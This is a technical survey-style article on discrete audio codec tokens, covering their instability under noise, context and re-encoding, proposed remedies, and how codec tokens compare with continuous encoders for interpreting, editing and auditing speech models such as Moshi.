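One study used Jensen–Shannon divergence, on a scale from 0 to 1, to measure how far noise shifts the frequencies of individual tokens. If a codec uses tokens A and B equally often for clean speech, and B and C equally often for noisy speech, half of each distribution overlaps and the divergence is 0.5. In real-world noise, codecs with a larger divergence tended to produce speech that a program rated as less natural (a correlation of −0.76 over 12 codecs). In white noise, the two were almost unrelated.

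### The same sound with different tokens

Loud noise changes the sound itself, so a codec that has to reproduce it should produce different tokens. A stricter test leaves the sound alone. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Inconsistency in Discrete Audio Tokens*, encoded 0.2-second slices of speech twice, once as part of the full recording and once cut out on their own. The samples in the slice were identical both times. The table shows how often the tokens matched:

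| Codec | Codebook 0 | Codebook 1 | Codebook 3 | Codebook 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 74.7% | 61.2% | 41.3% | 17.9% |
| DAC | 63.4% | 46.2% | 32.8% | 30.9% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 41.5% | 23.1% | 11.6% | 5.3% |
| FunCodec | 29.3% | 10.1% | 4.1% | 0.6% |

One cause is the encoder's receptive field, the stretch of audio that can affect one latent. Liu and colleagues calculate a field of 2,718 samples for a typical convolutional encoder, or 170 ms at 16 kHz. Almost every latent in a 200 ms slice would normally draw on audio from outside the slice, so the test is harsh, although slices of 300 and 400 ms gave a similar pattern. SpeechTokenizer's bidirectional encoder probably makes its tokens depend even more on context.

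A small change in the latent would matter little if it weren't for near ties between codewords. Suppose codebook 0 contains the values 0 and 10, and codebook 1 contains −5, 0 and 5:

```
latent 4.9:   0 + 5    = 5
latent 5.1:   10 + -5  = 5
```

The two latents are almost the same and the decoder receives the same sum, but both tokens differ. Errors spread down a residual chain for the same reason. Once codebook 0 switches to another codeword, codebook 1 has a different remainder to encode, and each later codebook can add near ties of its own. Liu and colleagues suggest that later codebooks hold more fragile acoustic information. Both explanations could be true, but the residual chain would produce a decline even if later codebooks held no more fragile information.

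Faint noise can push a latent across such a boundary too. In *StableToken*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added noise that left speech perfectly intelligible and counted the tokens that changed. On average, the noise changed 27% of SpeechTokenizer's tokens in codebook 0, 45% across codebooks 0 to 2, and 62% across all eight. The average across Mimi's eight codebooks was 53%.

Tokenizers trained on recognition were not much steadier, with rates of 26% for the 25 Hz version of S3, 31% for GLM-4-Voice's tokenizer and 39% for CosyVoice 2's. Song and colleagues point out that the recognition loss depends only on the final transcript. If tokens 17 and 52 both lead to the right word, training doesn't discourage the tokenizer from switching between them.

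### Small shifts and repeated encoding

Decoding tokens and encoding the resulting audio again also changes them. In *LILAC*, Yi, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that one such pass left 80.5% of EnCodec's tokens unchanged, but only 32.9% of Mimi's, 10.9% of FocalCodec's and 1.7% of DAC's. In their wider comparison, all 12 codecs changed at least 15% of the tokens.

DAC's figure may depend on the version. *Code Drift* (O'Reilly, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) used PESQ to compare the audio after 25 passes with the original. The 44.1 kHz version of DAC still scored 3.17, while the 24 kHz version fell from 4.30 after one pass to 1.28 after 25.

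They also shifted recordings in time by up to 2 ms, which a listener wouldn't notice. Codecs whose tokens changed more after this shift tended to lose less sound quality over repeated encoding, perhaps because these codecs record the exact timing of the waveform. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AudioCodecBench*, found a similar trade-off in the tokens themselves. Codecs with semantic training kept more of their tokens after a 2 ms shift, while those trained only to reconstruct audio generally kept more after ten rounds of encoding, though EnCodec was an exception. Frame length complicates the comparison, since 2 ms is 15% of an EnCodec frame but 2.5% of a Mimi frame.

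A codec's tokens can therefore be stable under one kind of change but not another, so anyone who calls them "stable" needs to specify the kind of change.

### Remedies

Liu and colleagues trained a codec to give similar latents for a slice of audio with and without its surrounding context, and for a recording before and after a slight phase change. Its tokens matched 96.1% of the time in codebook 0 and 57.2% in codebook 7. A text-to-speech model trained on them got 1.8% of words wrong, compared with 4.7% for the same design without the extra training.

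They attribute the improvement to consistency, but in their ablation, phase training alone lowered the error rate to 2.2% even though just 7% of tokens matched in the slice test, the same share as without any extra training. Better agreement between slices can't explain that result. The phase training may have made the tokens easier to predict in some other way.

StableToken handles near ties by voting. Five parallel branches each turn the latent into a string of bits, and the majority decides each bit. If the correct bits are 101 and the branches give 101, 101, 111, 111 and 001, three branches are wrong, but no bit is wrong in more than two of them, so the vote still gives 101. During training, a minority of the branches receive a noisy version of the recording, and a loss penalizes disagreement. This reduced the share of changed tokens to 10%.

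Stable tokens are useful only if they also preserve information about the speech, because a tokenizer that always produced the same token would be perfectly stable but preserve none. When Song and colleagues trained a decoder to rebuild speech from StableToken's tokens, 3.8% of the words in the rebuilt speech were wrong, compared with 4.3% for CosyVoice 2's tokens.

Van Niekerk, Letendre and colleagues (2026), in *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization*, remove information about the speaker and the recording conditions before making tokens. They match similar WavLM vectors across 251 speakers, find 12 numbers per frame that the speakers have in common, and cluster those. Small amounts of noise changed about half as many of their tokens as in the tokenizers they tested against. In text-to-speech at 12.5 Hz, their tokens gave a word error rate of 2.7%, compared with 3.6% for FocalCodec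 and 4.5% for Kanade. At 25 Hz, their error rate was close to Kanade's (2.0% against 2.1%).

LILAC's design guarantees that decoding its tokens into audio and encoding that audio again gives the same tokens. The encoder transforms the audio reversibly, keeps some of the resulting numbers and discards the rest. The decoder estimates the discarded numbers and reverses the transform. As a simplified example, suppose the encoder takes two samples, 3.2 and 4.1, and keeps only their sum, rounded from 7.3 to 7. The decoder might estimate a difference of 1 and output 3 and 4, or estimate a difference of 3 and output 2 and 5. Either way, encoding the output gives 7 again. Yi and colleagues tested this on 7,457 recordings, and the tokens were identical every time. The guarantee covers only audio that LILAC itself has decoded, and new noise or a shift in timing can still change the tokens.

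### What one can infer from a token, a sequence or a full frame

A single codebook 0 token from a distilled codec makes some speech sounds much more likely than others. The token's absence is weaker evidence against those sounds, because the same sound could have received a different token. A researcher who wants to label a token should first check how often it stays the same when the audio is shifted slightly, faint noise is added or the context changes. In a serial chain, a token from a later codebook means little without the tokens before it. Mimi's codebook 1 is an exception, since it approximates the whole latent.

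Sequences are more informative than single tokens because a model can learn that several tokens stand for the same sound. BigCodec's tokens, for example, matched HuBERT's poorly one at a time but predicted them well in sequence. However, Ashihara and colleagues found that the preceding tokens helped to predict the next one only in DAC's codebooks 0 to 4. In later codebooks, token frequency alone worked just as well.

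The full stack of tokens for a frame determines the exact vector the decoder receives. Two stacks with no tokens in common can still give almost the same vector, so it is safer to compare frames by their summed codewords than by their token numbers. The full stack also reflects some of the audio around its frame.

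## Does a discrete codec make a speech model easier or harder to interpret than a continuous encoder?

A discrete codec makes some kinds of interpretation easier and others harder. Reading a property such as pitch or emotion from a model's input is usually easier with a continuous encoder, because quantization discards information. Discrete tokens are better for keeping an exact record of what entered and left the model, or for changing one piece of it. Explaining how the language model uses its input is hard with either, and there are few direct comparisons.

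### Reading properties before and after quantization

A quantizer can't add information, so a good enough probe would never do worse on continuous vectors than on the tokens made from them. Real probes are limited, though, and can still do better on tokens if the information is in a simpler form there.

The DASB benchmark by Mousavi and colleagues covers more than speaker recognition. They also trained the same types of network on tokens and on WavLM's continuous outputs to transcribe speech, recognize four emotions and sort spoken commands into 18 types:

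| Input | Words wrong, English | Words wrong, Welsh | Emotion identified | Command type identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM, continuous outputs | 2.3% | 41.8% | 63.1% | 86.1% |
| WavLM clusters, 6 layers | 4.3% | 48.9% | 63.2% | 78.7% |
| SpeechTokenizer, 8 codebooks | 12.7% | 68.4% | 55.0% | 53.8% |
| Mimi, 8 codebooks | 14.0% | 91.6% | 51.1% | 53.8% |
| EnCodec, 8 codebooks | 16.8% | 84.5% | 44.7% | 40.0% |

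The first two rows are the closest comparison, because both start from WavLM. Clustering nearly doubled the error rate in English but left emotion recognition unchanged. The codecs did much worse, but their encoders and training also differ from WavLM's, so quantization may not be the main cause.

The networks also started with a random vector for each token, so they had to learn from scratch which tokens resemble each other. This hurts more when training data is scarce, and it may partly explain Mimi's score on Welsh. Mimi's tokens can carry the words of a language Mimi wasn't adapted to. In *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System*, listeners rated the intelligibility of Japanese speech 3.9 out of 5 after Mimi had encoded and rebuilt it, compared with 4.5 for the originals.

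Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?*, ran a similar comparison with a language model in place of the small networks. They took the last layer of HuBERT or WavLM and gave it to the language model either as continuous vectors or as tokens from 2,000 clusters. These are some of their results for WavLM with Llama 3.1, a text model with 8 billion parameters:

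| Task | Tokens | Continuous vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Words wrong, clean speech | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Words wrong, noisy speech | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| Phonemes wrong | 7.0% | 10.4% |
| Intent identified | 67.0% | 85.6% |
| Emotion identified | 36.1% | 65.9% |

Tokens did better only on phonemes. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest this is because clusters already resemble phonemes. Their continuous version also joined every two frames into one vector, which could have made short phonemes harder to separate.

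The 30-point loss on emotion contrasts with DASB, which found no loss on the same corpus but took its clusters from six layers, some early and some late. Wang, Li and colleagues clustered only the last layer and then merged repeated tokens, so that 17, 17, 17, 52 became 17, 52. The merging removed information about how long each sound lasted, which is often a clue to emotion. The early layers probably also carry more of the tone of voice. If so, much of the loss came from the choice of layer and the merging, and tokens made differently could have kept the emotion.

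AnCoGen, the model that translates speech into named attributes, offers a comparison between codec tokens and spectrograms. Sadok and colleagues report these results:

| Input | Bits per second | Content accuracy | Average pitch error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | 51,200 | 81.2% | 4.60 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 4,000 | 82.0% | 6.48 |
| BigCodec | 1,040 | 73.6% | 7.04 |

SpeechTokenizer matched the spectrogram on content with less than a tenth of the bits. However, it had an advantage because the content labels came from its teacher, HuBERT. On pitch, where it had no such advantage, both codecs did worse than the spectrogram. A spectrogram is also a fairly direct description of the sound, so we can't infer much from this test about how codecs compare with WavLM or HuBERT.

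Comparing a codec's latents with its own codewords keeps the encoder the same. In *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes*, probes on Mimi's latents matched or beat probes on its codewords in every task. But the study probed the codebooks one at a time, while Mimi's decoder receives all eight together. There seems to be no published comparison of Mimi's latents with the full set of codewords, so the total loss from quantization is unknown.

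### What a fixed list of tokens makes possible

Mimi's eight codebooks contain 16,384 codewords in total, and a researcher could list the sounds that each one occurs with. Such a list isn't possible for continuous vectors, because the same vector almost never occurs twice.

In practice, many tokens may have few occurrences to list. Wang, Li and colleagues combined frequent sequences of clusters into a vocabulary of 6,000 tokens, and the rarest fifth made up only 5% of all occurrences. Mimi's codebook 0 tokens occur much more evenly, but a list of single tokens still doesn't show how the codebooks combine.

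With a fixed list of tokens, researchers can also prove that a model lacks some information. If two recordings produce identical tokens, a model that receives only those tokens can't treat them differently, apart from random variation in its replies. For example, if turning up the volume left every token unchanged, the model couldn't detect the change. With continuous vectors, researchers usually have to rely on a failed probe, which is much weaker evidence that information is missing. However, the proof rarely applies to real recordings, because even faint noise changes many codec tokens.

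Tokens also take up much less storage than continuous vectors. At 1,100 bits per second, an hour of Mimi tokens takes about half a megabyte. HuBERT's continuous vectors take 819,200 bits per second, according to Wang, Li and colleagues, or about 370 megabytes per hour. But anyone who keeps the original audio can get the same vectors by running the encoder again, so the smaller size is mainly a convenience.

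Quantization makes Mimi harder to interpret because two codewords can match almost equally well, and because later codewords only correct earlier ones. Some of Mimi's other difficulties have little to do with quantization. Its 80 ms frames often straddle two speech sounds, but so would the frames of a continuous encoder running at 12.5 Hz. Mimi's codebooks share information about words and pitch, but the large version of WavLM also spreads information over 24 layers.

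Researchers can avoid both problems by turning the tokens back into vectors, as Wang, Feng and colleagues did when they trained sparse autoencoders on summed codewords to study accents. The analysis is then much the same as for a continuous encoder. Naming the features is difficult in both cases. With text models, researchers can have a language model summarize what activates a feature, but Paek and colleagues say that current audio models can't yet do this as reliably for sounds.

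### Editing tokens and editing vectors

A researcher can change one codec token from 17 to 52, an exact edit that others can repeat, and hear the result through the codec's decoder. HuBERT and WavLM have no decoder, so researchers must train one before they can listen to an edited vector. But Mousavi and colleagues warn that a strong decoder can mask deficiencies in the tokens, which is why DASB scores most tasks without one.

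Even the smallest exact edit to a token can be a large change, because it replaces one codeword with another. The new codeword can also create a combination that the decoder never received in training. With a continuous encoder, the vector can be changed by any amount in any direction.

Wang, Feng and colleagues edited codecs in this continuous way in their steering experiments. For speakers aged 18 to 30, their strongest edit with SpeechTokenizer raised the estimated age to 52. They decoded the edited vectors without matching them to codewords again, so the new voice may not correspond to any possible set of tokens. If so, a language model that works only with SpeechTokenizer's tokens could not produce exactly that output.

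Most of Moshi's text stream is padding, and *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) reports that inserting a single special marker into it forces the model to respond. This intervention relies on the text stream, so it isn't an advantage of the codec.

### How Moshi produces each frame

Moshi works with 17 tokens per 80 ms step: one text token for its own words, eight audio tokens for its own speech and eight for the user's. *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* describes the order in which it predicts them. At step 101, for example:

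1. The large Transformer takes in the tokens from all steps up to 100 and computes an internal state.
2. Moshi picks a text token based on that state. It may be a piece of a word or padding.
3. The small Transformer uses the state to predict Moshi's codebook 0 token for frame 101.
4. The small Transformer then predicts codebooks 1 to 7, one after another, for frame 100. These tokens run one step late, which makes the quality of the speech more stable.

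The Japanese team describes the small Transformer as predicting both the user's eight tokens and Moshi's own, while *RetroThinker* (2026) mentions only Moshi's. In a live conversation, Mimi encodes the user's tokens from the microphone audio.

Because of the delay, each codebook 0 token in the raw streams lines up with acoustic tokens from the previous frame. Anyone analysing the streams step by step first needs to shift the acoustic tokens back by one step.

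### What an auditor could miss by reading only the text

Moshi's text stream transcribes Moshi's words but not the user's, which enter the model only as audio tokens. An auditor also can't tell from the text whether Moshi said "sure" warmly or sarcastically, whether it laughed, or whether its voice changed halfway through.

The timing of the text can also be misleading. In Moshi, 65% of the text tokens in the training data were padding, which keeps the words roughly aligned with the speech. *FLM-Audio* (2025) describes a similar model that generates the text of each sentence all at once, then fills the text stream with waiting markers until the speech catches up. If the user interrupts this model, the text may contain words that it never spoke.

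The speech can also differ from the text. To create training data, the Japanese team turned a version of their model into a text-to-speech system and generated ten recordings of each written dialogue. They kept the recording whose automatic transcript best matched the text, but the overall word error rate was still 24.6%. Some of these errors probably came from the speech recognizer, and reading a prepared dialogue is a different task from conversation. Even so, with an error rate this high, an auditor shouldn't assume the text matches what such a model said.

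The audio tokens fill most of these gaps. With Mimi's decoder, an auditor can listen to both sides of the conversation and compare a transcript of Moshi's speech with its text stream. An auditor who also has Moshi's weights can feed the recorded tokens back into the model and recover its internal state at every step.

### Looking inside codec-based models

The internal states can contain information that appears in neither the text nor the audio output. Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, studied PersonaPlex, a model that listens and speaks at the same time, as Moshi does. They used a method called the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an internal state from an earlier layer:

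```
P(token y) = exp(w_y · h) / (sum of exp(w_v · h) over all tokens v)
```

Here h is the internal state and w_y is the output layer's vector for token y. The result shows which token the model would favor if it stopped at that layer.

In one example, a user asked PersonaPlex to compare renewable energy sources and "explain their pros and cons". PersonaPlex had to output silence while the user spoke, but its middle layers were predicting the user's next words. After "their", they favored "own" and "pro", and after "pros", they favored "and".

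Chang and colleagues then tracked how much probability the middle layers gave to the user's next codebook 0 token. It was high while the user spoke and dropped when the user finished. When the user interrupted PersonaPlex, the probability stayed low for seven or eight steps (about 0.6 seconds).

To test whether this delay matters, they interrupted three models with questions whose first word was essential, such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?" They also tried to shorten the delay by steering. They subtracted the average internal state during speaking from the average during listening, and added the difference to the model's state for the first three steps of the interruption. The table shows how often the reply mentioned the question's first word or a synonym:

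| Model | No interruption | Interruption | Interruption with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 74% | 40% | 72% |
| Moshi | 67% | 29% | 64% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 29% | 16% | 24% |

Correct answers from PersonaPlex fell from 49% to 28% when the user interrupted, and steering raised them to 45%. These figures have standard errors of about five percentage points. The results for PersonaPlex and Moshi are good evidence that the internal state after an interruption contributes to the missed words. The evidence for Raon-SpeechChat is weaker, because that model did badly even without interruptions.

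Tracking the user's next sound in this way requires tokens, because the probabilities are calculated over a fixed list of possible sounds. For a model with continuous inputs and text outputs, the logit lens can show which words an internal state makes likely, but not which sounds. Chang and colleagues used only codebook 0, so they could have missed the model tracking the user's pitch or loudness through the other codebooks.

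Neither steering nor patching depends on discrete tokens, since a language model's internal states are continuous whatever its input. Patching copies internal states from one run of a model into another. In the version described in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026), one run gets the real audio and the other gets silence. Copying a state from the audio run into the silent run shows how much that state contributes to the answer. According to the paper, most interpretability work on speech still observes internal states without changing them.

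In *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, Riera, Brusco and colleagues (2026) made more use of the tokens themselves. They connected two copies of Moshi so that each received the other's audio tokens directly, and generated 2,880 conversations about booking a medical appointment. Giving each token a set chance of being randomly changed let them disturb the connection by a known amount. At a 70% chance, the speech became unintelligible.

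Small recurrent networks were trained on the internal states to predict when a speaker was about to pause, and whether that speaker would then continue or give way to the other. These probes did better than chance up to 1.9 seconds ahead, even when they used only the listener's internal states. Random token changes made the probes less accurate.

Riera and colleagues call the results at long delays optimistic. All the conversations began from the same prompt, so the probes may have learned when people typically pause in this scenario. Random tokens also imitate a noisy phone line poorly, because they create combinations that real sound would never produce.

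### Tokens that are hard to predict

A language model's predictions are easier to interpret if a surprising token means that something surprising happened. Chung, Chen and Lee (2026), in *LLM-Codec*, argue that codecs trained for reconstruction make this less likely. They give the example of a speaker saying "hello" twice with slightly different pitch and breath, which a codec might encode as 1042, 3891, 2847, 1923 the first time and 1042, 3892, 2851, 1919 the second. A language model has to spread its probability over all such variants, so a low probability could mean an unexpected word or only a slight change in pitch or breath.

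Chung and colleagues retrained an existing codec, AUV, using a frozen text model. They added one loss to make the audio tokens easier for the text model to predict, and another to make the text model's internal states for speech more similar to those for the matching transcript. They then trained language models on tokens from several codecs and tested them on pairs of recordings. One recording in each pair had a change partway through, such as a different speaker or different background noise. The correct response was to assign a higher probability to the unaltered recording.

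Models trained on the original codecs' tokens were right 48 to 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 61.6% with the retrained codec. Its reconstructed speech was also slightly closer to the original than AUV's, so tokens can become easier to predict without making reconstruction worse.

Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, fell from 159,768 with AUV to 4,617 with the retrained codec. This drop overstates how much the tokens improved. Choosing evenly among AUV's 20,480 tokens would give a perplexity of only 20,480, so the model trained on them did far worse than uniform guessing. The retrained codec also came with already trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the language model), while the other codecs did not. With randomly initialized embeddings, its accuracy fell from 61.6% to 50.7%, so the trained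 embeddings may account for much of the gain.

What a language model learns also depends on how its training weights the codebooks. In *Discrete Audio Tokens*, Mousavi and colleagues trained the same language model on Mimi tokens twice, once with equal weights and once with the hundredfold weight on codebook 0 that Moshi's training uses. With the extra weight, the model preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones 60.2% of the time, up from 52.3%. Its score for detecting a change of speaker fell slightly, from 78% to 76%. They also applied each model's codebook weights when scoring the sentences, which could account for part of the difference. A full description of Mimi's tokens would apply equally to both models, so it couldn't explain why one of them is better at grammar.

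### The missing comparison

No study seems to have looked inside a codec-based model and a matching continuous-input model with the same methods. One candidate for comparison with Moshi is SALMONN-omni, since both can listen while they speak but SALMONN-omni doesn't take codec tokens as input. According to *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025), models like SALMONN-omni have to represent turn-taking explicitly, and SALMONN-omni generates special tokens when it switches between states such as listening and speaking. Moshi has no such tokens, so an auditor has to infer its turn-taking from speech and silence. This makes turn-taking easier to interpret in SALMONN-omni, the model with continuous input.

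Moshi and SALMONN-omni differ in many ways besides the codec, so comparing them would not isolate its effect. Wang, Li and colleagues came closer to a fair test by giving one language model the same encoder's output in continuous and discrete forms, although their discrete tokens came from clustering, not from a codec. Nobody appears to have published the equivalent experiment for a codec, which would train one language model on Mimi's latents and another on its tokens.
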